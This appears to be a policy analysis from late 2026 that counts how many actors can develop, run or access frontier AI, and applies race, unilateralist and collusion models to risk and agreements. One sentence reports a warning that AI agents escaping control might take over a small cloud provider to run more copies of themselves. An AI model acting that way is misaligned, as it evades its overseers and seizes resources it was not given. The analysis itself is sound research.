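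Neither rule would do much about a criminal group with a company registered in a country the rules don't name. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June, might not help either. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026), but reporting would be voluntary.

Large customers are easier to check than small ones. Someone who wants 20,000 chips for 90 days has to negotiate a contract worth more than 100 million dollars, and the provider will want to know who is paying. Sixteen H100s cost about 1,050 dollars a day. Sixteen H200s, which are enough to run K3, cost somewhat more, and an order of that size looks like any start-up's.

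There are also many providers. Nanos and colleagues list 323 companies that rent out AI chips, up from 209 in the previous edition, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. If 95 per cent of them checked every customer properly, 16 would not, and a customer who wanted to avoid the checks would need only one of those. The 2024 research that Gomes cites found public cloud regions with AI chips in 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of these regions and the rest of the world had 52, so identification rules that applied only to data centres in those two countries would miss about half.

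Gomes argues that strict access rules could make matters worse by driving users from monitored services to offshore providers and private machines. This objection is valid for hosted models, because the host can read the requests, but weaker for rented chips, because most providers already see little of what their tenants do.

Identification also fails when the user is not a customer. In September, Ilya Sutskever, who heads SSI, warned that small cloud companies have limited cybersecurity and that AI agents that escape control might take over such a company to run more copies of themselves.

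### When a customer counts as independent

A renter of compute counts as an actor if it trains or runs its own model. A hosted model's customer doesn't count as an actor, but it can still do harm, so an estimate of misuse needs to include it as a capable user. Both are capable, but neither is independent while its provider can and would cut it off.

Whether a provider would cut off a customer matters as much as whether it can. Any cloud company can cut off a customer, but one that never checks its customers won't cut off an attacker it doesn't know about. That attacker is independent in practice until somebody notices. The provider also has to act in time, because cutting off a customer after an attack has succeeded only prevents the next one. SpaceX can take back Colossus 1 but would give up billions of dollars a year by doing so.

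A customer with several willing providers is harder to classify. Suppose it could buy from k providers, each with a probability p of refusing it in a given year. Let q be the probability that a single decision, such as a government order or a chipmaker's quota, stops all of them. If the providers otherwise decide separately, the probability that the customer loses all access is:

P = q + (1 − q) × pᵏ

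With p at 50 per cent and q at 10 per cent, a customer with one provider has a 55 per cent chance of losing access. With three providers the chance falls to 21 per cent, and with ten it is just over 10 per cent. Adding more providers can't bring it below q. A customer with many providers doesn't depend on any one of them, but it still depends on any government that can give orders to them all. Chinese developers that rented from several companies in Southeast Asia were in this position before November.

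The result also depends on how much compute the customer needs. A group that runs GLM-5.3 on a few rented servers can move its files to any of several hundred companies, so it should count as independent unless the list includes a government able and willing to stop them all. If the same group wanted 20,000 connected chips to train a successor, it might find only one or two companies with an available cluster of that size, in which case it should count as dependent on them.

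## Combining the routes into one estimate

An estimate that combines these routes needs a date, a level of capability and a specific ability. The date here is 5 December 2026. The level is general capability as Artificial Analysis measures it, because its indices cover more current models than any test of cyberattack or biology. The ability differs by row.

| Who | Number | Counted or inferred | Assumption that moves it most |
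|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at the public frontier | 3 | Counted | How close to the leader they must be |
| Developers whose own model is within six months of it | 7–12 | 7 counted, the rest inferred | Whether the frontier includes unreleased models |
| Organisations with enough owned or rentable compute to train one | 35–170 | Inferred | Whether they also need the staff and methods (if so, 8–20) |
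| Those able to modify and run the best open model | 5,000–90,000 | Inferred | How many have the skill |
| Those with hosted access to a frontier model | Hundreds of millions | Inferred | Whether the model must also help with dangerous requests (if so, probably thousands) |

The groups overlap, so adding up the rows would count OpenAI five times. The first two rows count actors at a moving frontier, while the fourth is tied to one model. The fifth counts users rather than actors.

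### Three developers at the frontier

A developer is in the first row if its best public model beats the best one from late October. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above its predecessor. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 60, so all three developers had passed October's best.

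Google had only just caught up. Its best model ranked tenth on the index in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The field had looked more crowded in July, when the leader had 60 points and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers above 50, up from two in early June.

Measuring the distance in points instead of weeks makes the count depend heavily on the tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open model widened from 3 points to 12. An analyst who counted everyone within four points of the leader would have included that model's developer under the old tests and excluded it under the new ones. Private questions or answers now make up 60 per cent of the index, which may explain part of the change,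 since developers can't easily tune a model for questions they haven't seen. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one of the nine tests, which covers coding and command-line work.

A different index can change the order without changing who is near the top. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch AI's scale in September. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

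### Seven to twelve within six months

For the second row, a developer's best public model has to outscore every model that was public on 5 June. The best of those was almost certainly Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June with a four-point lead, and in July Artificial Analysis still scored Opus 4.8 exactly four points below it.

Four developers join the first three:

- Moonshot AI qualifies with K3.1 Pro. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time, Raschka found it level with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September.
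- SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 on 1 September, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 4.8 in July.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol 47.
- Amazon only just qualifies. Its model Ergo is level with Claude Fable 5, so Amazon will leave the list after 9 December unless it releases something better.

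Whether Z.ai falls inside the window depends on the index. Its GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's older Kimi K3 were the two best open models on version 4.3. In July K3 scored one point more than Opus 4.8, which would put a model of that level inside the window. But Raschka found that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, so a closed model had matched it by 23 April. On that measure, a model of K3's level is now more than seven months behind. DeepSeek's newest model tied with GLM-5.3 on version 5, so DeepSeek's case is about as strong as Z.ai's.

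Xiaomi may have a better claim than either. FutureSearch listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46 points in October, which matches K3.1 Pro if both scores are from version 5. Alibaba's highest score on version 4.3 was 40, two points below a smaller variant of GLM-5.3. ByteDance was ahead of Z.ai on Arena in March, but that result is too old to show where ByteDance ranks now. If all five qualify, the total is twelve.

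A ready-made list would not settle these cases. Epoch AI has no formal criteria for including companies in its database of frontier developers, and it has left out Alibaba because too little data is available. A list based on cyberattack skill might be shorter, since GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, was six to seven months behind.

### Inferring the three larger groups

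No public list shows everyone with enough chips to train a model within six months of the frontier. If a frontier run takes 10^26 operations, a developer whose methods are six months old would need the same number, because its older methods offset the easier target. That takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days. The developer would need only 13,000 with the leader's methods, or about 65,000 if it used the older methods and as much compute again for experiments.

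At the end of 2025, roughly 10 million H100-equivalents were operating outside the five big American laboratories. The figure may now be about 20 million, because world capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year but the leaders have probably taken more than their share. To turn that total into a number of organisations, suppose that each tenfold range of fleet sizes, from 100 chips to a million, holds the same amount of computing power. Kumar and Manning found a similar pattern for training runs, but for fleets it is only an assumption. The number of fleets larger than x is then:

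N(x) = K × (1/x − 1/X), where K = T ÷ ln(X/x₀)

T is the total of 20 million chips, X is the largest fleet and x₀ is the smallest. K is about 2.17 million, which gives 66 fleets above 32,000 chips. Adding the five laboratories brings the count to about 70. The count rises to 170 if a developer needs only 13,000 chips and falls to 36 if it needs 65,000.

There are enough chips for more trainers than that. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That would fill 62 clusters of 32,000 H100-equivalents each, but Google and a few large customers probably took most of the chips. Renting doesn't make the list longer either, because a tenant that takes over a whole cluster replaces the owner, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1.

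Most organisations on this list couldn't train a competitive model because they lack the staff and the methods. Counting only those that have both brings the total down to the 8 to 20 estimated from compute and past models. The second row's estimate of 7 to 12 overlaps with the lower part of that range.

The fourth row starts from the 10,000 to 100,000 actors who could probably run K3.1 Pro. If between half and nine-tenths of them could also fine-tune it with a method that needs little compute, such as low-rank adaptation, the range is 5,000 to 90,000. Only a few thousand could retrain all of its parameters. Everyone in the fourth row can have a model good enough for the second row, although they didn't build it. This is recent. On 27 October the best models with published weights scored 32 on version 5. Eight days later anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which scores 46.

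Hosted access is the hardest row to estimate, but the barrier is low. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists three companies that offer the model, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A task from the Intelligence Index cost $6.24 on average. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs a fifth less per token. Anyone with a bank card in a country these companies serve can afford that, which means at least hundreds of millions of people.

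Actors with access to a frontier model don't all get the same capability from it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which costs a tenth as much per task. An actor who uses it at low effort therefore gets results close to those of GLM-5.3, which scores 32.

Safeguards make a bigger difference for dangerous capabilities. When a request to Claude Fable 5.1 raises a safety flag, Anthropic can pass it to a weaker Opus model. That happened for about 4 per cent of the output in Artificial Analysis' tests, which mostly cover ordinary work. The share is presumably far higher for requests about breaking into networks. Customers who used the earlier Fable 5 through its API got a refusal unless they had arranged for another model to take over, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The fifth row would probably shrink to thousands if it included only people a developer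 has approved for sensitive work, judging by OpenAI's figures from April.

### Shared suppliers

Six of the seven developers counted in the second row are American, and the seventh is Chinese. All five uncertain developers are also Chinese. If the list includes governments that are willing and able to stop the developers on their territory, it has two independent actors, however many companies qualify. Leaving governments off the list removes the companies' dependence on them from the count, but the companies still rely on one another.

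Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed public map of these ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for news about 36 model developers for each month from November 2022 to October 2026 and collected more than 13,000 documents. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations, such as an investment, a partnership or a supply contract. The map covers about 9,700 organisations, although the raw data contained 15,406 names. For most of their analysis, they merged variants such as DeepMind and Google and dropped organisations that appeared only once or twice, which left 4,520.

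Cen and colleagues found 1,017 organisations within two steps downstream of Nvidia, following only supply relationships. Google and Amazon each had about as many, and OpenAI had 852. But an organisation two steps downstream of a company doesn't always depend on it. For example, Google rents cloud capacity to Meta, but a company that has downloaded one of Meta's models can keep using it whatever Google does.

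A better sign of a shared supplier is how many separate groups of companies it connects. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to group organisations that deal mostly with one another into clusters. In the chips and computing part of the map, Nvidia had ties to 165 organisations outside its own cluster. AMD came second with 48. Some ties are between direct competitors. Google and Anthropic, both in the first row, appear together in 44 of the 48 months, with Google as investor in 40 of them.

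Cen and colleagues also calculated an HHI, but it can't be compared with regulators' figures because it measures a company's share by counting its documented relationships, once for each month in which they appear. A multi-billion-dollar chip order therefore has the same weight as a small pilot project, and a deal that stays in the news for a year can count twelve times. For chips and computing, this method gives an HHI of 540 on the 10,000-point scale, a numbers-equivalent of about 18 companies. Akimitsu's market data give a numbers-equivalent of at most 1.4 for AI chips. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

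Cen and colleagues' numbers-equivalent for models is 27.6. They take this as a sign of good coverage because it is below 36, the number of developers they searched for. That seems weak support, because searching for 36 names would make those names prominent however good the coverage was. Neither Moonshot AI nor Z.ai was among the 36, and the search was in English, so the map probably misses many of the Chinese ties that matter for the second row. The relationships it does record seem accurate. When they checked 50 by hand, they confirmed 45 completely, found one error, and could no longer check the other four.

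Building products on other developers' models creates another kind of shared dependence. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The chairs regard the practice as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

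Companies like these rely on a few base models, though they could look like many separate centres of capability. Those that hold the weights can run the current model independently, but they depend on a handful of developers to keep publishing new ones. The same applies to the whole fourth row.

### A discount for correlated decisions

Survey researchers have a formula for a similar problem. When they interview several people from one household, each extra interview tells them less than an interview with a stranger would, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. They therefore replace the number of interviews, N, with a smaller effective number:

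N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two answers. Applied to AI, it would be the correlation between two actors' decisions, such as whether to train a larger model next year. Twenty actors with r = 0.3 behave like about three:

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 3.0

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each decision has variance σ², the average of N decisions with correlation r has variance σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N. The average of N_eff independent decisions has variance σ² ÷ N_eff. Setting the two variances equal gives the discount.

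| Correlation r | 7 actors behave like | 20 actors behave like | 200 actors behave like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

However many actors there are, the effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ r. With r = 0.3, going from 20 actors to 200 barely raises the effective number. That is plausible if the actors all react to the same chip shortage or the same new law.

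These numbers are only an illustration, because no one has a good measurement of r for AI developers. An analyst could estimate r from past choices, such as how often developers delayed or withheld a model at the same time, but there have been few such occasions. The formula also assumes that every pair of actors is equally correlated. In the second row, two American companies that might receive the same order from Washington are probably more correlated with each other than either is with Moonshot AI.

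The discount suits questions about how the actors will behave as a group, such as whether most developers would slow down together after a government order. It is wrong for estimating misuse by unrelated groups. If 50,000 groups can run a dangerous model and their decisions have a correlation of 0.01, the formula reduces the count to about 100. But if each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the expected number of attempts that year is five. Correlation can make the attempts come in waves without changing that average.

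### Hidden actors

Public indices can't rank a model that outsiders haven't tested. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, for example, and independent evaluators could not test it. Epoch AI's table also lists the AI co-mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system, without a score.

Counting unreleased models from known developers can remove names from the table but not add any. Suppose the best private model is three months ahead of the best public one. A developer would then have to match the public frontier of early September, when Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out, to be within six months of the true frontier. Amazon would drop out, and so would SpaceXAI and Meta, judging by their September models, although Meta has released a newer one since. Moonshot AI would be borderline. The second row would fall from seven developers to three or four, a larger change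 than any of the doubtful Chinese cases would make.

State programmes would add to the count. One per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 could fill six secret clusters, but six more would hardly matter in the third row, which already runs from 35 to 170. A programme that also had the necessary staff and methods would belong in the second row, where missing even one or two would be a noticeable error. An allowance of one or two is reasonable, though it is a guess. Such a programme would probably have to hire from the small pool of people who know how to train these models, and their disappearance from public work might be easier to notice than the chips.

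A stolen copy makes the most difference at the top of the table. Whoever steals Claude Fable 5.2's weights can run one of the best models in the world without its safeguards, but can't train its successor. The thief therefore wouldn't belong among the developers in the first row, but the number of actors free to run a model of that level would rise from three to four. If the thief published the weights, everyone in the fourth row with enough hardware could run the model too. The weights are probably on chips in several companies' data centres, because Anthropic rents nearly all its computing power.

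## How the number of actors changes risk and agreement

Forecasters use the number of actors to model at least three things: the chance that somebody causes a disaster, how much rivals sacrifice safety for speed, and whether rivals can keep an agreement to slow down. More actors usually make all three worse, but at very different rates, and who counts as an actor differs among the models.

### Harm that any one actor can cause

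Some harms need only one willing actor. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of causing such a harm in a given period, the probability that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 2 per cent, P is 10 per cent for 5 actors, 33 per cent for 20 and 87 per cent for 100. Large groups are dangerous even if almost all their members are harmless. With p at only 1 in 10,000, P is 39 per cent for 5,000 actors and nearly 100 per cent for 90,000.

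*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about states. Officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system, and several powers doing so would amount to "global Russian roulette". If each power independently took a 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 per cent for two powers and 41 per cent for five.

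An actor who causes harm may mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Every member wants what is best for everyone but judges the step's value with some random error. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more that member is likely to overestimate the step's value. In the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive*, who thought such secrecy fuelled the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it.

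Suppose the true value of a step is −1 and actors' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly thinks the step worthwhile 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with twenty. If the true value is −2, each actor is wrong only 2.3 per cent of the time, so even careful, well-meaning people can have a p of about 2 per cent.

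Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the actors to share their information and reasoning, although sharing may itself be dangerous and people often still disagree afterwards. Another is to demand stronger evidence before acting, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their estimate because the winner has probably overestimated. If the values of possible steps also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, four actors should each wait for an estimate above 1. A step worth −1 then goes ahead 9 per cent of the time instead of 50, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

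The third remedy is to defer to the group, through existing laws, a vote or an honest guess at how a vote would go. In the same example with five actors, a majority would approve the harmful step 3 per cent of the time, whereas at least one actor would take it 58 per cent of the time if each decided alone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February.

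One reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that the curse doesn't apply to rational agents, because they allow for their own fallibility. Another, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that much historical progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical objection is weaker for open weights, because a developer who publishes a dangerous model by mistake can't take it back. None of the remedies for the curse restrains someone who wants to do harm.

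### Trading safety for speed

In a race, the danger comes from what actors do to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety does.

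Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

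Safety falls as n rises because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
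|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close, which is more likely with five teams than with two.

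Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk, which is lowest when nobody knows anything about them. By contrast, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that quickly learning that a rival has stopped can lower the risk. In its model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. As they advance, the risk grows of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. The argument extends to any number of firms, because the last one still active would want to stop, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes.

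The two results are compatible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only adds pressure, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. Developers who want to slow down together therefore need to know whether their rivals have stopped more than they need to know how good their rivals' models are.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each extra laboratory adds to the risk of catastrophe. The paper starts from an illustrative scenario in which three racing laboratories have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With two laboratories the risk is 53 per cent, and with four or five it is 81 per cent. The risk stops rising at four because each laboratory already spends as much of its compute on research as the model allows. The 75 per cent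 figure is an assumption, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

In the same scenario, limiting all three laboratories to the same pace of research cuts the risk to 6 per cent, a much larger reduction than removing one competitor achieves. If only one laboratory slows to that pace, the risk is still 57 per cent. Gan also finds that extra laboratories don't always make each one race harder. If every laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure to compete for the prize peaks at three laboratories, though total risk keeps rising up to five, the largest number in Gan's calculations.

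In Gan's model, each laboratory keeps its own compute when others join. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the racing firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. The firms are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Adding firms still makes development faster and less safe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

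These models assume that decision-makers weigh the danger carefully. In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe choices depended on the state of the race rather than on the level of risk. If executives behave similarly, they may not slow down when the danger grows, contrary to what the models predict.

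### How many can keep an agreement

The standard economic model of how firms sustain a secret agreement to restrict output is a rough guide to agreements that limit AI development. In the model, N identical firms choose how much to produce in each period. If they all hold back, they share the profit a monopoly would make. A firm that cheats earns more for one period, but the others then punish it by competing at full strength forever.

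Patience, δ, is the value a firm puts on a dollar of profit in the next period compared with a dollar now. Keeping the agreement pays if:

agree ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ cheat + compete × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

With a straight-line demand curve, this holds when δ is at least:

(N + 1)² ÷ ((N + 1)² + 4N)

The table shows each firm's profit per period if a monopoly would earn 100:

| Firms | Compete | Agree | Cheat, for one period | Patience needed |
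|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.4 | 50 | 56.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 20 | 36.0 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 5 | 27.6 | 0.85 |

Cheating on an agreement becomes more tempting as firms are added because each firm's share of the agreed profit shrinks faster than the profit it can take by cheating. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) shows that when N firms sell identical products and compete on price, collusion can last only if each firm values a dollar of profit next period at no less than (N − 1) ÷ N dollars today. This threshold rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty.

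In practice, a period is the time it takes to detect cheating. If firms discount the future by 10 per cent a year and detection takes a year, δ is 0.91, and even twenty firms could keep the output agreement. If there is also a 30 per cent chance each year that somebody wins the AI race for good, which would make later punishment useless, δ falls to 0.64. That is high enough for four firms to keep the agreement but slightly too low for five.

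Concentration measures are most useful here, because an agreement depends on how many large actors have to restrain themselves. A tiny firm with no chance of catching up can do little damage to it.

Even so, a higher concentration index doesn't always mean an easier agreement. Garrod and Olczak (2014) find that collusion is harder when the largest firm has more capacity or the smallest has less. If shares reflect capacity, four firms with 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of a market would probably find it harder to agree than four with 30, 30, 20 and 20, even though the first group's index is twice as high.

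Small groups also may not always find it easier to agree. Coleff and Rubbini (2025) point out that competitive profits fall faster than collusive ones as firms are added, so the reward for agreeing can grow. In the table, an agreement raises profits by 12.5 per cent for two firms and about 450 per cent for twenty. Davies and Olczak, in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, note that the usual theory fits unspoken coordination better than explicit cartels, and that the evidence shows few clear patterns. A public agreement on AI could have inspectors and written terms, which should let it include more members than a secret cartel could.

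Vasconcelos shows in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* that a potential entrant can break an agreement among existing firms in a growing market, even when all of them could have cooperated after the entrant arrived. AI is a growing market, so counting only today's leading developers makes an agreement look easier to keep than it is.

An AI developer that cheats on an agreement to slow down may endanger itself, unlike a firm that cheats on a price-fixing agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can sustain a slowdown only if the risk of a shared disaster is high enough. At moderate risk, they may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. In that case, a slowdown is harder to sustain the longer firms can hide their internal models, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

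When an agreement needs every member's approval, the formula for the chance that at least one actor goes ahead also gives the chance that at least one refuses. If twenty governments each have an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good treaty, the treaty fails about a third of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

### Unequal, correlated and deterred actors

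The formula for the chance that at least one actor causes harm assumes that all actors are equally likely to do so. Suppose instead that one of twenty actors has a 40 per cent chance of causing harm and the rest have none. The average is still 2 per cent, but the total risk is 40 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if every actor had a 2 per cent chance. All of the risk comes from one actor, so removing ten of the others would not reduce it.

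Correlated decisions lower the chance that anyone acts. If each actor's annual chance of causing harm, p, is zero in nine years out of ten and 20 per cent in the tenth, p again averages 2 per cent, and twenty actors have about a 10 per cent chance of causing harm in any given year. But in the bad year, several are likely to act. Similarity can also increase the risk in a race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more closely correlated. Lowering the risk estimate to account for correlated decisions is therefore no substitute for modelling the race.

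Deterrence lowers p itself. If the threat of punishment halved p to 1 per cent, the risk from twenty actors would fall from 33 to 18 per cent. But a threat works only on actors whom others can identify and reach. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain American and Chinese restraint by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres. Such a threat might deter a government or a large laboratory, but it would be unlikely to deter an anonymous group that runs a downloaded model on sixteen rented chips.

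The size of the prize can matter more than the number of racers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a winner that raced avoids catastrophe 85 per cent of the time. If W is 1 and the countries are evenly matched, a mutual moratorium is worth 0.5 to each, and racing alone is better once it raises a country's chance of winning above 59 per cent. If W is 0.2, the moratorium is worth 0.9 and racing is never better, because even certain victory by racing is worth only 0.85.

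### The danger of too few actors

Having as few capable actors as possible, which these models seem to favour when taken alone, carries its own risks. A sole developer, or the government that controls it, could use its AI to dominate everyone else, and nobody would have a comparable system to resist with. A single decision-maker can also make mistakes, which Bostrom and colleagues illustrate with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule removes the bias that comes from having many actors but does not protect against the tallest person's mistakes. In the earlier example with five actors, a harmful step would go ahead 16 per cent of the time under this rule, five times as often as under a majority vote.

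A single provider is also a single point of failure. Suppose the world relies on advanced AI to defend its computer networks, and each provider has a 10 per cent chance of failing through an attack, bankruptcy or political interference. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing every provider is 10 per cent with one provider, 1 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with three. If each provider also has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of losing every provider plus the chance of at least one disaster comes to 12 per cent for one provider, 5 per cent for two, 6 per cent for three and 10 per cent for five. Two is then the best number if both outcomes are equally bad. These inputs are invented, but one provider is best only if independent failures are rarer or less harmful than assumed here. Providers that share a chip supplier or a cloud company would give less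 protection.

Limiting the number of developers could also benefit existing companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect incumbents and their profits. A new entrant also doesn't always make a race worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging competitors can help in some circumstances, but so can adding a cautious public project, because private firms may respond by taking more care.

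### Which count each model needs

For harm that any one actor can cause, the right number is a fixed-bar count of everyone who can run a model good enough for that harm, including those who would first have to remove its safeguards. For general capability, that count is in the thousands or tens of thousands. A forecaster should divide these actors into groups with different values of p, the probability that an actor causes the harm. The risk depends on the number of actors, N, multiplied by p, so a precise count is of little use if p could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

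The right count for the race models is the moving-frontier count, because only actors who might win have a reason to cut safety to win. That count is 3 developers on a strict definition and 7 to 12 on a looser one. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A forecaster should model them separately, with N at 2 for the governments.

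For an agreement, N is the number of actors who could break it by themselves, plus those who could soon acquire the means. An agreement to limit frontier training has to account for the 8 to 20 organisations with the chips, staff and methods, even if only three of them lead today. An agreement not to publish dangerous weights has to cover every developer that has them and anyone who might steal them. If governments can enforce the terms on their own companies, as few as two governments may need to agree, but inspectors would still have to watch all the developers.

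The same policy can push these counts in opposite directions. In Gan's model, laboratories that published all their findings immediately would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, since none could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice publication is delayed and also reaches foreign rivals. If the laboratories also published their models' weights, more people could misuse the models.

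## Forecasting whether a rule can still work

Governments and AI companies have proposed four main kinds of rule for advanced AI, and whether each can work depends on a different group of actors.

| Rule | Who decides whether it works | Present number | It fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Developers within six months of the frontier | 7–12, of which 6 are American | A developer of dangerous models falls outside the law |
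| A slowdown | Developers who could continue alone | 3 at the frontier, 8–20 able to train a model close to it | An outsider catches up |
| Chip controls | Chipmakers, and owners of chips already sold | 1 manufacturer of almost all leading chips, 35–170 fleets big enough for a frontier run | Untracked chips are enough to train a dangerous model |
| Controls on use | Actors who can run the best open model | 10,000–100,000 | Someone publishes a dangerous model |

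A forecaster also needs to know how many exceptions a rule can have and still work. If a law makes six of the seven leading developers publish their safety plans, the public still learns about most of the frontier, but a ban on publishing dangerous weights fails as soon as one developer ignores it.

### Which developers the laws cover

Three American states and the EU have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. The dates and deadlines for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

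| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
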